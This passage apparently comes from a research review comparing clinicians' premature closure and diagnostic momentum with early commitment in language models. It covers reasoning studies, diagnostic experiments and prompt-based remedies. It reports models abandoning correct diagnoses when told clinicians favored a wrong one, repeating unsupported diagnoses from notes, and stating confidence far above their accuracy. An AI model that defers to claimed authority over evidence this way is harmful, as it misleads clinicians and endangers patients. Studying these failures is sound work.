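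The confidence measurements from Countdown are less convincing. For this task, Gai and colleagues compared each forced answer with the correct answer, not with the model's own final answer. If the model fails, its agreement with the correct answer stays low and flat, which their measure treats as premature. A less accurate model will therefore seem to commit earlier even if it doesn't. The same problem weakens their finding that harder versions of Countdown produce more premature confidence after training. (Their remedy, progressive confidence shaping, penalizes early confidence during training.)

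Premature confidence also exists before this kind of training. Among base Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones showed it more often on chemistry questions. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models' final answers to recall questions were easier to predict early in their reasoning. Larger models store more knowledge, so some of their early confidence may be justified.

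The most direct comparison of training stages suggests the opposite. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, gave addition problems to Olmo-3-7B after each of three training stages. The model first learned to imitate example responses, then learned to favor the better of two responses, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check.

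Reasoning written by the third version led to more accurate answers than reasoning from the others, no matter which version read it. Dalton also blocked the model's access to individual sentences in its reasoning. Blocking a sentence about a carried digit affected later predictions more in the second and third versions than in the first. Later training seems to have made the model depend more on its written reasoning, which is the opposite of deciding first and explaining later. These results come from one small model doing addition, and most of the analysis excludes responses that never finished.

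*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 with versions that have DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. At 32 billion parameters, the answer formed in later layers in the version with this training, but the difference was much smaller at 7 billion. This layer comparison doesn't measure how early in the text the model settles on an answer.

The role of human preferences is still conjecture. Hiremath and Hiremath suggest that people rate confident, coherent responses more highly and so train models to commit, but they did not compare a model before and after such training. Dalton's second stage used a judge model's preferences and did not test whether those preferences favored direct replies. A test would train copies of one base model with different rewards, give them each case piece by piece, and record when each copy first answers and whether it revises.

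### Evidence that arrives from outside

Nearly all of these experiments give the model a complete question at the start, so any change of answer comes from further calculation, not new evidence. Unlike a doctor who settles on a diagnosis before seeing the biopsy result, a model that settles on an answer halfway through a math problem already has all the information and may have finished the useful work. Early settling within one chain of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model would ignore a later finding.

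Conditioning on earlier text should carry over more directly to conversations, which also contain what the model wrote before. Kumaran et al. and Li et al. both hid or replaced a model's earlier replies and found some effect of this kind. If the surrounding program deletes the reasoning between turns, only the replies can have this effect. Outside evidence may also break a commitment more easily than the model's own checking does. Liao et al.'s models had to find the planted error by themselves, while a laboratory report can contradict a diagnosis outright.

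Studies of agents come closer to the interactive case. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action agents preferred as they reasoned about 1,004 decisions. The preference changed 6.0 times on average and typically settled around the middle of the reasoning. Before it settled, 68% of sentences were about reading the state of the world, compared with 29% afterward. These figures describe reasoning within a single decision and don't show how the agents responded to the next observation.

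The tool-choice results of Datta and colleagues may bear on how agents search for confirming evidence. If agents choose medical tests or log files the way they chose tools in that study, they usually settle on a choice before they start reasoning, and longer reasoning would do little to improve it. But the tools in that study took no arguments, and many requests may have had one obviously suitable tool.

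Researchers could estimate how much of any early commitment comes from a reasoning model's own text by forcing it to answer just before and after it receives a finding of known strength. They could then compare the change in its probabilities with the change Bayes' rule predicts, and repeat the test over several findings, with and without the earlier reasoning in view. Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar test, but they used a single piece of advice and a model that answered immediately.

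## Comparison with early closure and diagnostic momentum in clinicians

Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far a piece of advice should have moved a model's confidence. Researchers who study physicians can rarely do this, because a hospital chart does not record how probable the doctor thought each disease was. Much of the clinical evidence on premature closure comes from reviews of errors after they happened.

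Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, collected 100 errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and judged seven errors to be nobody's fault. In the other 93 they identified 548 contributing factors. Problems with the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of cases, and problems with thinking to 74%. The most common single cause was premature closure, which they defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

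All 100 cases were errors, so the study cannot show how often physicians stop considering alternatives and turn out to be right. The definition also fits almost any wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepted, since a doctor who kept considering the alternatives would often have avoided the error.

### Judging a diagnosis after the outcome

Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may see bias in reasoning they would otherwise have accepted, as Newman-Toker warns in a commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Laura Zwaan and colleagues tested this in 2017 by asking physicians to look for biases in written cases. The physicians reported more biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis. They also disagreed about which biases were present, even though they were experts in diagnostic error (Martínez and Martínez, 2026, *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation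 bias in diagnostic vignette studies*).

This objection applies to much of the literature. Awanzo and Thompson describe a study of patients who had to move to intensive care within 48 hours of leaving the emergency department. The reviewers identified premature closure as the most prominent bias in misdiagnosed cases, but they already knew from the transfer that something had gone wrong.

One remedy is to code what people do and say without regard to whether their decisions were correct. Abdulmohdi (2026) did this in *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making*, observing 23 students as they cared for a mannequin simulating a patient whose condition was getting worse. Abdulmohdi found 166 instances of bias, 24 of them premature closure. But a count like this includes shortcuts that worked, and one person did most of the coding.

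*Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* used physicians' own explanations of their diagnoses, and premature closure was again among the three most common types of error. This study has a different weakness, which is that it assigned each error to a single cause, although it acknowledges that poor diagnostic skill, such as trouble interpreting scans, may cause premature closure.

Hindsight is less of a problem for studies that compare physicians who received different information, because nobody has to judge whether a particular doctor was biased.

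### A triage note and a misleading clue

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Their breathlessness could mean worsening heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit, and in 4.1% of visits this note mentioned heart failure. The table compares what happened next in visits with and without that mention, after adjustment for differences between the patients.

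| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time until that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

If a mention of heart failure in the nurse's note had been good evidence against an embolism, fewer of these patients should have turned out to have one. The 30-day rates were about the same, so the physicians seem to have tested less without good reason. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true rate could have been up to 0.23 percentage points lower when the note mentioned heart failure. The difference in emergency diagnoses also depends on very few patients. About 4,400 visits had a mention of heart failure, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% amounts to two embolisms,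 compared with the ten or eleven expected at the other group's rate.

The patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure had lived with it longer and had fewer risk factors for embolism than the other patients, and Ly and colleagues could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. Some patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that it was heart failure again. Ly and colleagues think anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

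Physicians ordered more tests for the explanation in the note and fewer for its rival, which looks like confirming search. This doesn't show lock-in, because a physician who never ordered the embolism test had no contrary result to ignore.

A physician can also order the right test but misread the result. One form of this error is called predecisional information distortion. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, define it as evaluating new information with a bias toward the leading option.

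Suppose a physician thinks disease A is twice as likely as disease B, which makes A's probability 67% if these are the only two. The physician then gathers four findings, each equally likely under either disease, so the probability should stay at 67%. If the physician judges each finding to be 1.5 times as likely under A as under B, the odds of A rise from 2 to about 10 and its probability rises to 91%, even though the physician considered every finding and none favored A.

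A physician who favors diagnosis A over diagnosis B could distort each finding by overrating how well it fits A or by underrating how well it fits B. Nurek and Kostopoulou point out that the usual method cannot distinguish between the two because it measures only the total advantage that the leading diagnosis gains. They examined newer rating scales that can, and asked whether using these scales changes the distortion they are meant to measure.

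*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022) describes three experiments in which physicians with high initial certainty asked for less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often. Showing physicians a list of possible diagnoses early on did not reduce the bias. The researchers suspected that seeing their own diagnosis on the list reassured physicians, so in the third experiment they left out the most likely diagnosis and asked physicians to "also consider" the others.

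*Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* tested whether a misleading clue does more harm when it comes first. Fifty-eight medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 written cases, reading the history, examination and laboratory results on separate screens. In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had undergone surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, which might suggest that the cancer had returned. Each student saw four cases with a misleading clue at the beginning, four with one at the end and four without one.

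| | No clue | Clue at the beginning | Clue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Wrong diagnoses that matched the clue (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Only the early clue significantly reduced reading time. Students who had seen it read the subsequent physical examination 16% faster than students who had seen no clue. This would be expected if they had already decided on a diagnosis, but the researchers acknowledge that the students could also have kept reading just to look for support for it.

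The evidence that position affects accuracy is weaker. The difference between 0.11 and 0.17 was not statistically significant, and the number of mistakes that matched the clue was about the same for both positions. Students were also told to work as quickly as possible and that "the first impression is often correct", which may have encouraged them to close early.

### Diagnostic momentum

In diagnostic momentum, one clinician's early commitment to a diagnosis influences the next clinician. Writers usually trace the idea to the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, who included it in lists of clinical biases in the early 2000s. Later authors have not always treated it as a separate bias. Abdulmohdi's catalogue of 12 biases, adapted in part from Croskerry's work, omits it but includes framing, in which the way others present information unduly influences a clinician.

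Case reports such as the one about the man with glioblastoma infer diagnostic momentum from the chart after the diagnosis has proved wrong. A direct test gives some clinicians a wrong diagnosis and others none. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) did this with a mannequin simulating a heart attack. The mannequin told every participant that he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. Depending on the group, he added that the doctor had called it an emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism. Participants had four minutes to assess him, or five if they had heard the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism.

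| | No diagnosis given | Heart attack | Embolism (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 students: correct diagnosis | 92% | 94% | 27% |
| 156 students: correct, or ordered an ECG | 98% | 96% | 54% |
| 44 physicians: correct diagnosis | 95% | not tested | 65% |
| 44 physicians: correct, or ordered an ECG | 100% | not tested | 91% |

In the groups that heard the wrong diagnosis, 60% of students and 26% of physicians repeated it. The family doctor had only spoken to the patient by phone, so the diagnosis probably added little to what participants could learn by asking the patient themselves.

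The participants' choice of tests is evidence that they looked for information that would confirm the diagnosis they already had in mind. Physicians who had heard "embolism" were more likely than the other physicians to order a blood test for clots (52% compared with 17%) and less likely to give nitroglycerin, a drug for heart-related chest pain (21% compared with 76%). Both groups asked a similar number of questions. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to diagnose the heart attack.

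The effect on physicians may be smaller than it looks. Meyer and colleagues stopped that part of the trial early because the interim result was strong, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overestimate effects. Nearly all the physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), which would probably have revealed the heart attack. The scenario ended before test results could change anyone's mind, so the trial shows that clinicians can adopt a wrong diagnosis they are given, but not that they keep it despite contrary evidence.

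Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, found that a suggested diagnosis had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. They gave medical interns six referral letters from family doctors, two with no suggested diagnosis, two with the right one and two with a wrong one. The 39 interns in the analysis scored 0.46 on average without a suggestion, 0.57 with a right one and 0.51 with a wrong one.

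The suggestions shortened the interns' lists of possible diagnoses from an average of 1.85 without a suggestion to 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. The shorter lists did no measurable harm, but the cases ended with the letter, so the interns saw no later findings that could favor a disease they had left out.

Staal and colleagues propose that inexperienced doctors may have resisted the suggested diagnosis because they reason more analytically. But Meyer's students were more easily misled than the physicians, which counts against this explanation. The two studies may differ because of how participants got their evidence. The interns' letters included the relevant findings regardless of what the interns believed, while Meyer's participants had to ask for them, so a wrong label could affect what they learned. If so, an inherited diagnosis causes much of its harm by misdirecting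 the search for evidence.

*Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (2012) found that physicians tended to accept suggested diagnoses whether or not earlier suggestions had been consistently correct.

None of these experiments tests the most distinctive part of diagnostic momentum, which is that certainty grows as a label passes from person to person. In Meyer's and Staal's experiments, the diagnosis was passed on only once. Staal and colleagues also found that the interns' confidence was almost the same with a wrong suggestion (6.4 out of 10) as with none (6.2). There is good evidence that a wrong label can mislead the next clinician, but the evidence that certainty grows along a chain of clinicians still comes mainly from case histories.

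### Bias, poor knowledge or reasonable inference

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, objects to calling the student results a bias. Students cannot know that the researchers planted a clue to mislead them. The clue is one more piece of clinical information, and a rational diagnostician should change the probabilities in response to it. Norman argues that a program following Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of the wrong disease, and reports confirming this with an AI model for the cirrhosis case.

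The way the researchers selected cases strengthens Norman's argument. They deliberately chose misleading clues, but in ordinary practice a striking feature often points to the right disease. Clinicians who habitually follow such features could therefore do badly in this experiment and still diagnose well in a clinic.

Norman concedes that a Bayesian program would give the same answer wherever the clue appeared. The students' faster reading after an early clue therefore needs another explanation. Reading faster might still be sensible for a student who is in a hurry and already fairly sure. Judging whether it was sensible would require knowing how strongly each clue and each later finding should have counted, which the experiment did not estimate.

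Another objection is that the students knew too little. They scored only 0.27 even without a misleading clue, so bias isn't needed to explain most of their mistakes. Norman has long argued that gaps in knowledge cause many diagnostic errors, and the researchers who ran the student experiment take a similar view. They cite earlier studies in which misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases.

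Graber and colleagues' finding that poor knowledge was uncommon suggests the opposite, although reviewers may find it easier to see that a doctor stopped too soon than to see what the doctor didn't know. Meyer and colleagues have more direct evidence. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who got the case right had done no better on a knowledge test than those who got it wrong. Students who had listed the typical features of heart-attack pain on a questionnaire were no more likely than other students to ask the patient about them.

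That test covered basic facts, such as the symptoms of a heart attack, but not how to tell a heart attack from an embolism. Meyer's physicians also resisted the wrong label better than the students did, as one would expect if knowledge or experience helps. The most plausible explanation is that knowledge protects clinicians only when they can recall it at the right moment, and that a wrong label makes them less likely to recall it.

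### Remedies for clinicians

Norman finds little evidence that teaching clinicians to notice biases, the most obvious remedy, reduces diagnostic errors. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* likewise reports that attempts to protect physicians by improving their reasoning processes have "largely failed".

That trial taught medical knowledge instead. Ninety-one residents at eight Brazilian hospitals practiced on cases of either chronic diarrhea or jaundice, comparing similar diseases and receiving feedback. A week later, the researchers primed them to think of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, then gave them cases that resembled those diseases but had other causes. Because each resident had studied only one of the two symptoms, the researchers could compare prepared and unprepared residents on the same cases. The training targets the knowledge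 gap described in the student experiment, but it has to be repeated for each group of similar diseases.

In structured reflection, a physician writes down several possible diagnoses and considers which findings make each one more or less likely. Staal and colleagues report that earlier experiments showed this reduces errors due to bias. In their own study, they asked interns to list alternative diagnoses only after all six cases, because the question itself might have made them reflect.

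Checklists and diagnostic time-outs (planned pauses to reconsider a diagnosis) have a similar aim, but they are supported more by that rationale than by trials showing fewer errors. Martínez and Martínez recommend pausing and considering several hypotheses early to counter anchoring, and deliberately looking for contrary evidence to counter confirmation bias. They argue that a remedy works well only if it matches the bias. Matching them would be hard in a hospital, since they also report that experts often cannot agree on which bias is present.

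Other remedies change the information or the people involved. Meyer and colleagues cite work in which emergency departments had fewer adverse events after physicians began systematically checking one another's cases. Ly and colleagues suggest that triage notes should give symptoms instead of diagnoses. This would prevent some wrong diagnoses from spreading but would also discard correct ones. In Staal's experiment, 17% of interns recognized a twisted ovary without a suggestion, compared with 50% when the letter suggested it. Only 12 interns saw each version, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

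### The same cases for residents and ChatGPT

Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT the written cases from five earlier experiments with a total of 265 Dutch residents. In three experiments, the case itself included misleading information, either a distracting clue or a description of the patient as disruptive, for example aggressive or distrustful. In the other two, the residents first evaluated a diagnosis or a Wikipedia article about a disease, then diagnosed patients with similar symptoms that had another cause. The table shows the proportion of correct diagnoses for residents and for GPT-4, which is now an old model.

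| | Residents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No distracting clue | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Clue at the beginning | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Clue at the end | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Neutral patient, then disruptive patient (first experiment) | 0.64, 0.54 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Neutral patient, then disruptive patient (second experiment) | 0.51, 0.41 | 0.63, 0.50 |
| Without, then with an earlier look-alike case | 0.55, 0.39 | 0.75, 0.75 |
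| Without, then with an article on a similar disease | 0.70, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Distracting clues misled both medical residents and GPT-4, but an earlier case that looked similar misled only the residents. GPT-4 didn't change its answers even when Schmidt and colleagues explicitly asked it to keep the earlier cases in mind.

The figures for GPT-4 probably come from very few cases. Its scores of 0.58 and 0.25 are consistent with seven and three correct answers out of 12, and the drop for disruptive patients could be a single case in each experiment. The researchers were surprised that a patient's behavior could affect the diagnosis, but one changed answer is little evidence that it did. The difference between early and late clues is also about one case.

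The residents, the students and GPT-4 all did somewhat worse when the misleading clue came at the beginning than when it came at the end. But the experiment with students found no significant difference, and GPT-4 received each case all at once. In these studies, the evidence that misleading clues cause errors is much stronger than the evidence that they cause more errors when they come early. In MINT, moving genuine laboratory results earlier made GPT-5-mini answer sooner, with almost no change in accuracy.

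### Giving models a clinician's diagnosis

The closest equivalent of Meyer's experiment gives a model a case together with someone else's wrong diagnosis. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) did this with five models. Accuracy fell when the prompt contained a misleading diagnosis, and fell further, to 35.5%, when the prompt attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist. This attribution multiplied the odds of following the wrong diagnosis by 2.92. The models' stated confidence was 41 points higher than their accuracy, and it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

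Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, studied the effect of authority on a larger scale, using all the cases from MINT. Seven models received all the evidence over several turns and gave a diagnosis without answer options. They were then told that either experienced clinicians or neighbors without medical training favored a particular wrong diagnosis, and could reconsider.

All seven models ended up less accurate when the advice came from clinicians, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. The next table shows the percentage of all cases in which each of four models abandoned a correct diagnosis.

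| Model | Changed to a wrong diagnosis (clinicians) | Declined to answer (clinicians) | Changed to a wrong diagnosis (neighbors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Med42-70B | 33.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

When GPT-5-mini changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after receiving clinicians' input, it adopted their suggestion 88% of the time. MedGemma-27B did so 97% of the time.

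The two messages differed in wording as well as source. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the adviser, GPT-5-mini was 6.9 points less accurate with the clinicians' advice than with the neighbors'. Its gap across all the cases in the main experiment was about 14 points, so other differences in wording and conversation may account for roughly half of it.

Models that had reached the right diagnosis from the complete evidence often gave it up, even though the clinicians offered no new findings. It is reasonable to give more weight to an experienced clinician than to a neighbor, but the prompt did not say how often the clinicians were right. We therefore cannot calculate how much weight they deserved, whereas Kumaran and colleagues could do so for their adviser.

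ROUNDS tests over-switching more than momentum, because each model had committed to its own diagnosis before it received anyone else's. Meyer's participants, by contrast, heard the wrong diagnosis first and then had to look for evidence.

Another part of ROUNDS more closely resembles how agreement can build up in a chart. Fang and colleagues told models that five clinicians were divided between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. GPT-5-mini was right 62.4% of the time when one of the five supported the right diagnosis and 90.0% when four did. Med42-8B, a smaller medical model, rose from 20.1% to 91.6%. Agreement among five doctors is better evidence than one doctor's opinion if they reached it independently, but not if they copied the same note. If models count opinions without taking their source into account, they could be persuaded by a diagnosis that several clinicians had only copied.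 ROUNDS did not vary whether the opinions were independent, so this remains to be tested.

Misleading information can continue to affect a model after better evidence arrives. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* inserted evidence that favored a wrong diagnosis into 318 cases. Stronger versions of this evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points, and the models' extra belief in the wrong diagnosis persisted after they received all the original evidence. Norman's objection also applies here. A finding that supports a disease should still count for something at the end, so persistence alone is not an error. The results show that the later evidence did not outweigh the false evidence, but they do not show that the models gave the false evidence too much weight.

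### Passing a diagnosis from one model to another

Hospitals increasingly use AI to write notes that another AI may later read. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether an unsupported diagnosis spreads this way. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before such tools existed and had one model rewrite a passage in each record in two versions. The second version added a disease that the record did not mention, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Other models then summarized the patient's stay from the whole record. The two versions differed only in the added disease, so any extra mention of that disease in the summaries must have come from the addition or from chance variation.

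Gemma-4-26B, the main model that read the records, repeated the added disease in 24.6% of cases when that disease often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16.1% when it does not. For five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diseases and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The rates depended partly on the length of the text about the added disease. When a different model wrote shorter additions, Gemma repeated only 10.2% of the related diseases and 8.3% of the unrelated ones.

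The added diseases spread to the summaries, which nearly always described them as possible and upgraded them to confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. This is only part of diagnostic momentum, in which a diagnosis both spreads and comes to seem more certain. The result differs from Lin and colleagues' finding that summaries of conversations often present an open question as settled. The difference may arise because medical notes mark uncertainty with standard phrases that a model can copy.

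Mentioning a disease only as a possibility can still do harm if a doctor orders tests for it. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that 14 of the added diseases were unsupported. Seven of these reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. General quality scores for the summaries did not reflect these errors.

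Liu and colleagues tested only one handover, but diagnostic momentum in a hospital builds over many. Even a small chance at each handover that a possible diagnosis is passed on as confirmed could add up. If this happened to 0.6% of possible diagnoses at each handover, and nobody removed or corrected any, about 6% would be listed as confirmed after ten. Liu and colleagues recommend testing several rounds.

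The results also suggest that models did not defer to text just because an AI wrote it. When a model rephrased doctors' notes without changing the content, the summaries were about as good as those based on the originals. Summaries got worse when the record contained AI-written summaries of earlier notes, so the content of those AI-written summaries seems to have caused the decline.

### Similar errors and their causes

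Clinicians and models both follow misleading clues and can both adopt someone else's wrong diagnosis, but the reasons may differ. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. A language model doesn't get tired over a shift, although its answers can vary from one run to the next on the same case. Physicians also overestimate the likelihood of diseases they have seen recently. A model that starts a new conversation for each patient normally has no information about recent patients, and in Schmidt's experiments look-alike cases did not sway GPT-4 even within the same conversation.

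Time pressure also affects clinicians and models differently. Awanzo and Thompson list it among the main contributors to bias in emergency care, where delay can be fatal. A model may have a limit on its turns or a price for each test, but these affect its choices only through its training or the text it receives.

Models' deference to authority partly resembles that of clinicians. Awanzo and Thompson describe ambulance crews who doubted their own decisions when hospital staff grumbled or rolled their eyes, and doctors who feared blame. A model faces no such consequences, yet the word "clinician" in a prompt can change its diagnosis, perhaps because it has learned from medical text that clinicians' opinions are usually right. On medical exam questions, the four medical models in ROUNDS were affected by 20 to 38 points, compared with 5 to 15 for the three general models. That is consistent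 with medical training increasing deference, but Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after such training.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a shared label such as anchoring does not prove that clinicians and models fail on the same cases. It adds that they might, because models learn largely from text written by people and could pick up the same misleading habits. Overall scores cannot settle this. On SDBench, for instance, physicians scored 20% and o3 scored 79%, but these scores don't show whether o3's mistakes were on cases that physicians also missed.

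If a hospital uses a model to check its doctors, the model will catch fewer of their errors when it tends to misdiagnose the same patients. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients and the model misdiagnoses 10%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2% of patients, and the model will correctly diagnose 90% of the patients the doctors got wrong. If the doctors also misdiagnose every patient the model does, both will be wrong about 10% of patients, and the model can catch only half of the doctors' errors.

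## Remedies that change the prompt or the procedure

The simplest remedies add a few sentences to the prompt that tell the model to pause and consider other diagnoses, much as a clinical checklist does for a physician. More elaborate ones change the procedure around the model, for example by making it argue against its own diagnosis or by storing its hypotheses in a separate program. None of them requires retraining. But a model that commits less readily may also wait too long, order unnecessary tests or abandon a correct diagnosis, and these problems must be weighed against any gain.

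### Telling the model to abstain

Handler and colleagues tried to reduce early answering with a stricter safety prompt. Their ordinary multiple-choice prompt already allowed models to abstain. The safety version added that a model "MUST abstain" unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. In open-ended conversations, it told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty instead of speculating if they lacked information.

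The table shows how often, in percent, each model answered when it should not have, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the safety prompt.

| Model | MedQA, right option removed | Health conversations | Hostile questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
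| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |

On the altered multiple-choice questions, the average fell from about 70% to 48% on both MedQA and AfriMed-QA. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The average for the other four models fell from about 69% to 52%, and their accuracy on the intact questions dropped by only one percentage point.

Whether the prompt is worth using depends on what share of questions have no right answer. Those four models gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 unanswerable questions and one fewer right answer per 100 answerable ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the prompt does more good than harm when more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable, as half were in this test.

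The safety prompt did not seem to make models too cautious in conversation. When a conversation already contained enough information, they asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere about 3.5% of the time with either prompt. However, the safety prompt may shorten the list of hypotheses a user sees. Grok 3's reply about hand tremors discussed possible causes in detail without the safety prompt, but with it the reply mentioned them only briefly and focused on getting the patient to a clinician. The reply's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

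These tests gave the models no further evidence after they replied, so the results can't show whether the prompt affects lock-in or how long a cautious model would wait. Waiting could be a problem, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 left about a fifth of its MedQA cases unanswered in MINT. Withholding the question until the end avoids this, but only if someone other than the model decides when the evidence is complete.

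A system can also directly control when a model stops gathering evidence. *VeriDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that does this with a component called closure control. When the researchers removed it, models tended to stop earlier and gathered too little evidence.

### Listing more hypotheses

When a model considers too few hypotheses, the obvious remedy is to ask it for more. Lin and colleagues had two models keep track of one, three or five hypotheses about what the user wanted. The table shows how often the final answer satisfied the clarified request.

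| Hypotheses maintained | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Three | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Five | 19.1% | 5.0% |

A longer list of hypotheses helped Pro and hurt Flash. But all six figures are far below the 43.2% success rate that Lin and colleagues report for ordinary conversations without the instruction. If the tasks were comparable, the prompt greatly reduced success even when it asked for a single hypothesis, so this is a poor test of whether considering more hypotheses helps.

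The average contamination score was also much higher with several hypotheses, at 1.029 versus 0.177 in ordinary conversations. Lin and colleagues suggest that listing hypotheses without eliminating any lets old ones persist. Part of the increase may be an artifact, because an answer that lists the old interpretation as a possibility contains a trace of it by definition. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed little, with success at 44.3% and contamination at 0.182.

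*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) measured separately whether a model generated the right explanation and whether it chose that explanation. They took 100 solved problems from technical forums, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. In the interactive methods, a model generated questions for a simulated user to answer, then named one cause. Another model call scored the answer from 0 to 100, with 100 for the right component and fault, and about 50 for the right general area. They also scored every hypothesis the model had recorded along the way.

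| Method | Hypotheses recorded | Questions asked | Best hypothesis recorded | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4.3 | 0 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Up to five questions | 4.5 | 5.0 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 21.0 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Solution Investigator Agent (SIA) | 9.0 | 5.2 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and prunes the weaker ones, recorded almost five times as many hypotheses as the direct method. Its best hypothesis was only slightly better, and its final diagnosis was worse. The comparison is imperfect because Tree of Thoughts recorded even the ideas it pruned, while the direct method mostly recorded the alternatives in its final answer. Still, every method's final choice scored at least ten points below its best hypothesis. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since the user may not know the detail that would identify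 the right cause.

### Rebuilding after a correction

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce lock-in by telling a model to discard its earlier assumptions after the user's clarification and rebuild its answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% with an ordinary clarification to 27.5%, and the score for contamination by the old interpretation fell from 0.100 to zero. These percentages fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40, so the gain may be only four tasks, which could easily be chance. The other 72.5% of answers failed without any detectable contamination, so most of the failures in this test must have had some other cause.

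Restating everything in a new chat also throws away earlier work that may still be good. Li and colleagues found that models wrote worse Python functions after losing their earlier replies, and a new chat carries the same risk.

Lin and colleagues' two-phase policy tries to stop a wrong interpretation from taking hold at all. Before writing anything, the model identifies the unresolved details that would substantially change its answer. If there are any, it asks the user about the most important ones. Once the user has replied, the model removes every interpretation that the reply contradicts, adds any new one that the reply suggests, and writes the answer from scratch. If H is the current set of interpretations and c is the clarification, the updated set is:

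H′ = {z in H that are consistent with c} ∪ {new interpretations suggested by c}

With the memo for "tomorrow's review", the model would first ask the user what kind of review it was. Once the user said it was an engineering postmortem, the model would drop the board meeting from its list and start again from the user's draft.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong interpretation | Average contamination score |
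|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0.00 |

The test may have involved only 10 or 11 responses per policy. For example, 27.3% and 0.82 match 3 and 9 out of 11. Lin and colleagues present these experiments as small checks of the mechanism and caution against treating them as a general solution.

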